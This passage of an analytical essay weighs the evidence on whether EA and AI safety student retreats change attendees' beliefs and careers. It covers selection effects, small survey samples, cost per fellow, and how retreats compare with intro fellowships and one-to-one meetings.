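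An organiser at Tufts University tried a four-day EA retreat in Maine as a replacement for the intro fellowship. It covered AI risk, global health, animal welfare and ethics. Levin, whose essay had partly inspired the retreat, came to talk about AI governance. Eight students attended, five of them newcomers. Soon afterwards, four of the five newcomers were still involved. Two had joined a more advanced fellowship, one was about to go on another retreat and one had come to the group's events. Organisers at Stanford and Harvard had told the Tufts organiser that only about 10% of students who start an EA intro fellowship stay involved.

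The comparison overstates the retreat's advantage because of how its students were recruited. Only four of the 21 students who filled in the group's general application expressed interest in the retreat, and two made it their first choice. The organiser then wrote individually to students who already seemed thoughtful and excited about EA, and about half of them accepted. An intro fellowship with the same students would probably have kept far more than 10% of them too. The feedback scores also resembled those from an ordinary fellowship, which surprised the organiser, who had found the students more excited than any fellowship group and felt much closer to them. Organisers often have little besides the mood of a weekend to judge it by, and in this case the mood suggested a better result than the scores did.

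Other organisers have wanted to be more selective. In *We Ran a “Next Steps” Retreat for Intro Fellows*, about an EA retreat, an organiser guessed that 40 to 50% of the fellows attending were highly engaged, and thought the retreat would have been considerably better with 80 or 90%. This is probably true, but choosing more engaged fellows would also have improved the group's later record even if the retreat had changed nobody. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post Mortem* describes a similar EA event for about 40 people, half of them the "most promising" members of their groups. Its organisers regretted not deciding beforehand what would count as success.

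*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, describes a survey of intro fellows at the University of British Columbia, whose programme was a reading group rather than a retreat. At the first and last of seven sessions, fellows rated their agreement with the sentence "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale. The mean rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, while the median stayed at 3.5. Josh had hoped that strong arguments would be enough to redirect many students, but concluded that the effect on their plans was probably modest.

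Even the small rise may not be real. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can compare a student's first answer with their last, and six fewer people answered the second time. If those six had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence alone would have raised the mean by the same amount. But the method costs little to run, and it would work better at a retreat, where few people leave halfway through.

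Lucy and Josh's own experience is more encouraging for retreats. They founded their group after a three-day Global Challenges Project workshop in May 2024, where organisers they met convinced them they could run one. In its first year, the group ran programmes for about 50 people. A weekend that barely affects most attendees could still be worthwhile if it occasionally leads to a result like this, though it is unclear how many others at that workshop did nothing afterwards.

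Rare effects are hard to detect. At a retreat with 40 newcomers, two to four people would substantially change their priorities if Levin's guess of 5 to 10% is right. Suppose an organiser also followed 40 similar students who stayed at home, and found four changes among those who went and none among the others. If those four students would have changed their priorities anyway, there would be about a 6% chance that all of them ended up in the retreat group. With only two changes, the chance would be about 25%. In practice, a few of the students at home would change their priorities too, making the result even less clear.

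Fodor and Tidmarsh studied a weekend EA conference in Melbourne in September 2023. They surveyed attendees beforehand and about six months later, and did the same with people in the Australian EA community who had not gone. Seventy-eight people completed both surveys. The 20 measures included how many EA events people attended, how much priority they gave to AI risk and when they had last applied for an EA job. Only donations changed differently in the two groups, and Fodor and Tidmarsh thought this was probably because some people in the comparison group gave once a year.

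The result counts against the idea that a weekend greatly changes most attendees, but it can't rule out smaller effects. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five moving up a point on the scales. If 10% of attendees had changed their lives, the sample would have included about four of them. The comparison group also had fewer EA friends and made much larger donations at the start. The event studied was a conference, where people can go home in the evening, unlike at a retreat.

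The most relevant follow-up is from a three-day AI safety retreat in Berlin, although no student group ran it. *AI Safety Europe Retreat 2023 Retrospective* (Wache, 2023) reports that all 67 attendees were already working on AI safety or intended to. Four months later, 36 of them answered a survey. Seven said the retreat had influenced which area they worked in, including one who had quit a job to move into AI safety. Five had applied to MATS because of the retreat, and two got into its in-person programme. Wache left out projects and applications that people said they would have pursued anyway.

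At the end of the weekend, nine people said they would start projects. Wache would have guessed that about five would follow through, but more than nine attendees started one. This slightly supports the 2022 report by HAIST and MAIA, because it suggests that intentions stated on the last day of a retreat can last after people go home. If nobody who ignored the survey changed priorities, the seven who did would be about 10% of attendees, at the top of Levin's range. But these people had already chosen the field. Helping them find a better project or a collaborator is useful, but much easier than persuading a student who expected to become a software engineer. There was no comparison group, so the estimate of what would have happened anyway comes from the attendees themselves.

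In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) found that none of 17 larger programmes, including the Global Challenges Project, had published a comparison group either. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and that people this motivated were the most likely to enter the field anyway. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme's main goal was to get talented people into AI safety careers faster. Retreat organisers could make the same argument, but they would then need to estimate how much time a weekend saves.

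### Whether the new beliefs are well founded

The best evidence of how a Harvard and MIT retreat affects someone's beliefs is a single blog post, *Are we cooked?*, by a Carnegie Mellon student. On the flight to the March 2026 workshop, before anyone there could influence them, the student wrote down their opinions. They thought companies had exaggerated the AI race with China to escape regulation. They were "very anti-company" and doubted that working at one would do much good in the long run. They also thought the world wouldn't end within five years and that students should stay at university and build solid foundations. The student later cautioned that these were partly passing thoughts, stated more strongly than they had held them.

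Some of these views changed quickly. By Friday night, the student had started to see reasons for joining a leading AI company and wrote that "maybe working at OpenAI isn't inherently wrong" if one's intentions were good. On Saturday, speakers repeatedly said AI might automate research within two or three years. Many people also expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, within two to six years. On the flight home, the student thought there were real reasons to expect AI to automate all research very soon, but was still uncertain about superintelligence.

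The student's other views did not change. They still planned to go to graduate school, despite hearing that academic work might have too little impact in the time left. They also wanted full regulation of AI, and had learned that many researchers who thought superintelligence was near shared this view but seemed to think full regulation was unrealistic.

As Banerjee would have predicted, the student moved towards the group on timelines (forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive), where many speakers agreed and a listener could hardly check their reasoning between talks. The student's change of heart about companies is also open to question. Eric Gan of Redwood Research advised the student to criticise companies without condemning the people who work there, and some attendees from companies were plainly worried about AI themselves. Meeting them gave the student good evidence about their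 motives, but much weaker evidence that joining their companies makes AI safer.

One attendee pointed out that the student kept saying superintelligence couldn't replace "true knowledge", and the student began to wonder whether this was a way of coping. This was a better conversation than the ones Banerjee described, because it led the student to examine one of their reasons instead of giving them a conclusion, but it also pushed them toward the group's views.

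The student caught a cold and blamed the nineteen-hour Saturday. For a couple of days after the workshop, they also had an "alone" feeling, which they described as more reflective than depressing, and they found that other attendees feel it too. Levin might see this as the reflection he wanted retreats to produce, but it might also come from leaving two days of constant company for an ordinary campus.

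UCLA's EA group ran an AI safety retreat in 2022 that was intended to help participants form their own beliefs. According to McCline, an organiser, most of the 12 participants (nine undergraduates and three graduate students) already planned to work on AI safety. They held structured debates, then spent most of Saturday writing their own forecasts of how AI would develop. One participant said they had previously relied on a weighted average of senior researchers' opinions, but now had their own model, which they could revise in light of new evidence. This answers Banerjee's worry about deference better than anything in the published programmes of the Harvard and MIT retreats.

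The participants had too little to disagree about. Most expected artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) in under 15 years. A new paper from Google's DeepMind laboratory had heavily influenced them. The organisers admitted that people who expected it to take longer were underrepresented, and that including machine learning experts who expected slower progress would have led to more defensible beliefs. A commenter pointed out that no professors, postdocs or industry researchers had taken part.

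AI has progressed quickly since 2022, so the participants may well have been right to expect fast progress. But the 12 students had similar starting points and wrote their reports after a day of talking to each other, so their forecasts were not independent. They also had little time to reconsider, because the organisers devoted Sunday to "positive peer pressure" to apply for AI safety opportunities or start a project.

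### Whether a retreat is the best use of effort

The Tufts organiser compared the time needed for a retreat and an intro fellowship, assuming 12 students in each. The costs in the last row are based on the numbers given in that row.

| | Four-day EA retreat | EA intro fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics beforehand | 30 hours | 20 hours |
| Organisers' time at the event or in meetings | 140 hours | 72 hours |
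| Professional guests' time | 60 hours | None counted |
| Total time | 230 hours | 92 hours |
| Money | About $9,000 for 8 fellows | About $1,800 for 12 to 14 fellows |

The retreat therefore took 2.5 times as many hours per fellow as the intro fellowship. The organiser reduced this to 1.7, reasoning that the organisers had benefited from the weekend themselves and would not have spent all those hours on EA work otherwise, and that students should be meeting professionals anyway, perhaps at other events. These points are fair, but the organiser did not show how they added up to 1.7, and the raw figures already favour the retreat. They leave out session planning, which took longer than all the other preparation, though a second retreat could reuse much of that work. They also assume 12 fellows, when only eight came. Dividing by actual attendance gives about 29 hours per fellow at the retreat,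 compared with fewer than eight for the intro fellowship.

The retreat cost about $1,125 per fellow, roughly eight times as much as an intro fellowship. The organiser thought that 12 to 14 fellows could have attended for $11,000 in total, which would still be about six times the cost per fellow of an intro fellowship.

Retreats can be much cheaper. In *We ran the first West Coast EA Retreat (a retrospective)*, AK, Alex and colleagues report spending about $15,000 on a weekend for 63 people in April 2026, or roughly $240 each. But many attendees slept badly, and the organisers recommended providing more beds. Attendees also complained about a tiring schedule that included seven hours of talks with one half-hour break. The organisers were also short of sleep and thought this had probably caused mistakes. They concluded that intro fellowships and one-to-ones were better ways to introduce people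 to EA, and that retreats could do more for people who already knew the subject.

The Harvard and MIT groups pay for a retreat in addition to the intro fellowship and hold it afterwards, so the Tufts comparison fits them poorly. They need to know whether a weekend retreat does more for students who have just finished the fellowship than anything else they could offer in the same amount of time.

Levin's estimates of organising time cover only preparation, and at Tufts the event itself took 200 of the 230 hours. He estimated that Harvard's EA retreat in spring 2022 took about 10 to 12 hours to prepare: three or four to book the retreat centre, five or six to communicate with attendees and two to plan the programme. His policy retreat in Washington took about 35 hours. The Harvard retreat was easier to prepare because the workshops already existed, the venue provided meals, there were no professionals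 to recruit and the organisers had recent practice from the Washington event.

The Essex retreats need more preparation than either of Levin's. A half-time job is roughly 960 hours a year, or 120 hours for each of the eight annual retreats that CBAI wanted to run. That excludes the student organisers' work and the weekends that about ten guests give up. The guests' time may be the most valuable, since many of them do AI safety research during the week and need the weekend to rest.

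One-to-ones on campus are the obvious alternative to retreats, and Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative used them successfully in 2025–26, when more than 15 of its members found paid fellowships or full-time jobs in AI safety. It called its intro fellowships its most impactful offering and told other groups that one-to-ones were probably their most neglected tool. One guest became an organiser after dinner on an ordinary Tuesday and is now chief of staff at METR. Georgia Tech's leaders have about four one-to-ones a week with new people. If each takes an hour, the 230 hours in the Tufts estimate would cover more than a year of these meetings.

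The Georgia Tech group also thinks that people need frequent contact before they will consider changing careers. This is a reason to prefer conversations throughout a term to a single weekend, unless the weekend starts relationships that continue afterwards.

However, Georgia Tech also took promising members and organisers off campus that year, on a policy trip to Washington and to a conference in Berkeley. Some of its students had also been at the Essex retreat in April 2025. The selection effect applies to one-to-ones as well, because organisers deliberately gave the most time to the people they thought most promising. Nearly all the members who went on to competitive fellowships or seemed likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early.

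At a workshop in August 2024, about 15 organisers of university AI safety groups voted on 21 claims about how to run one, including whether fellows should read during meetings and how selective a group should be. None of the claims was about whether retreats work, and the published summary mentions retreats only among the events that groups reserve for members. The organisers strongly agreed that a group should run a few programmes well instead of running many. A small group that followed this advice would have to decide what to give up before adding a retreat.
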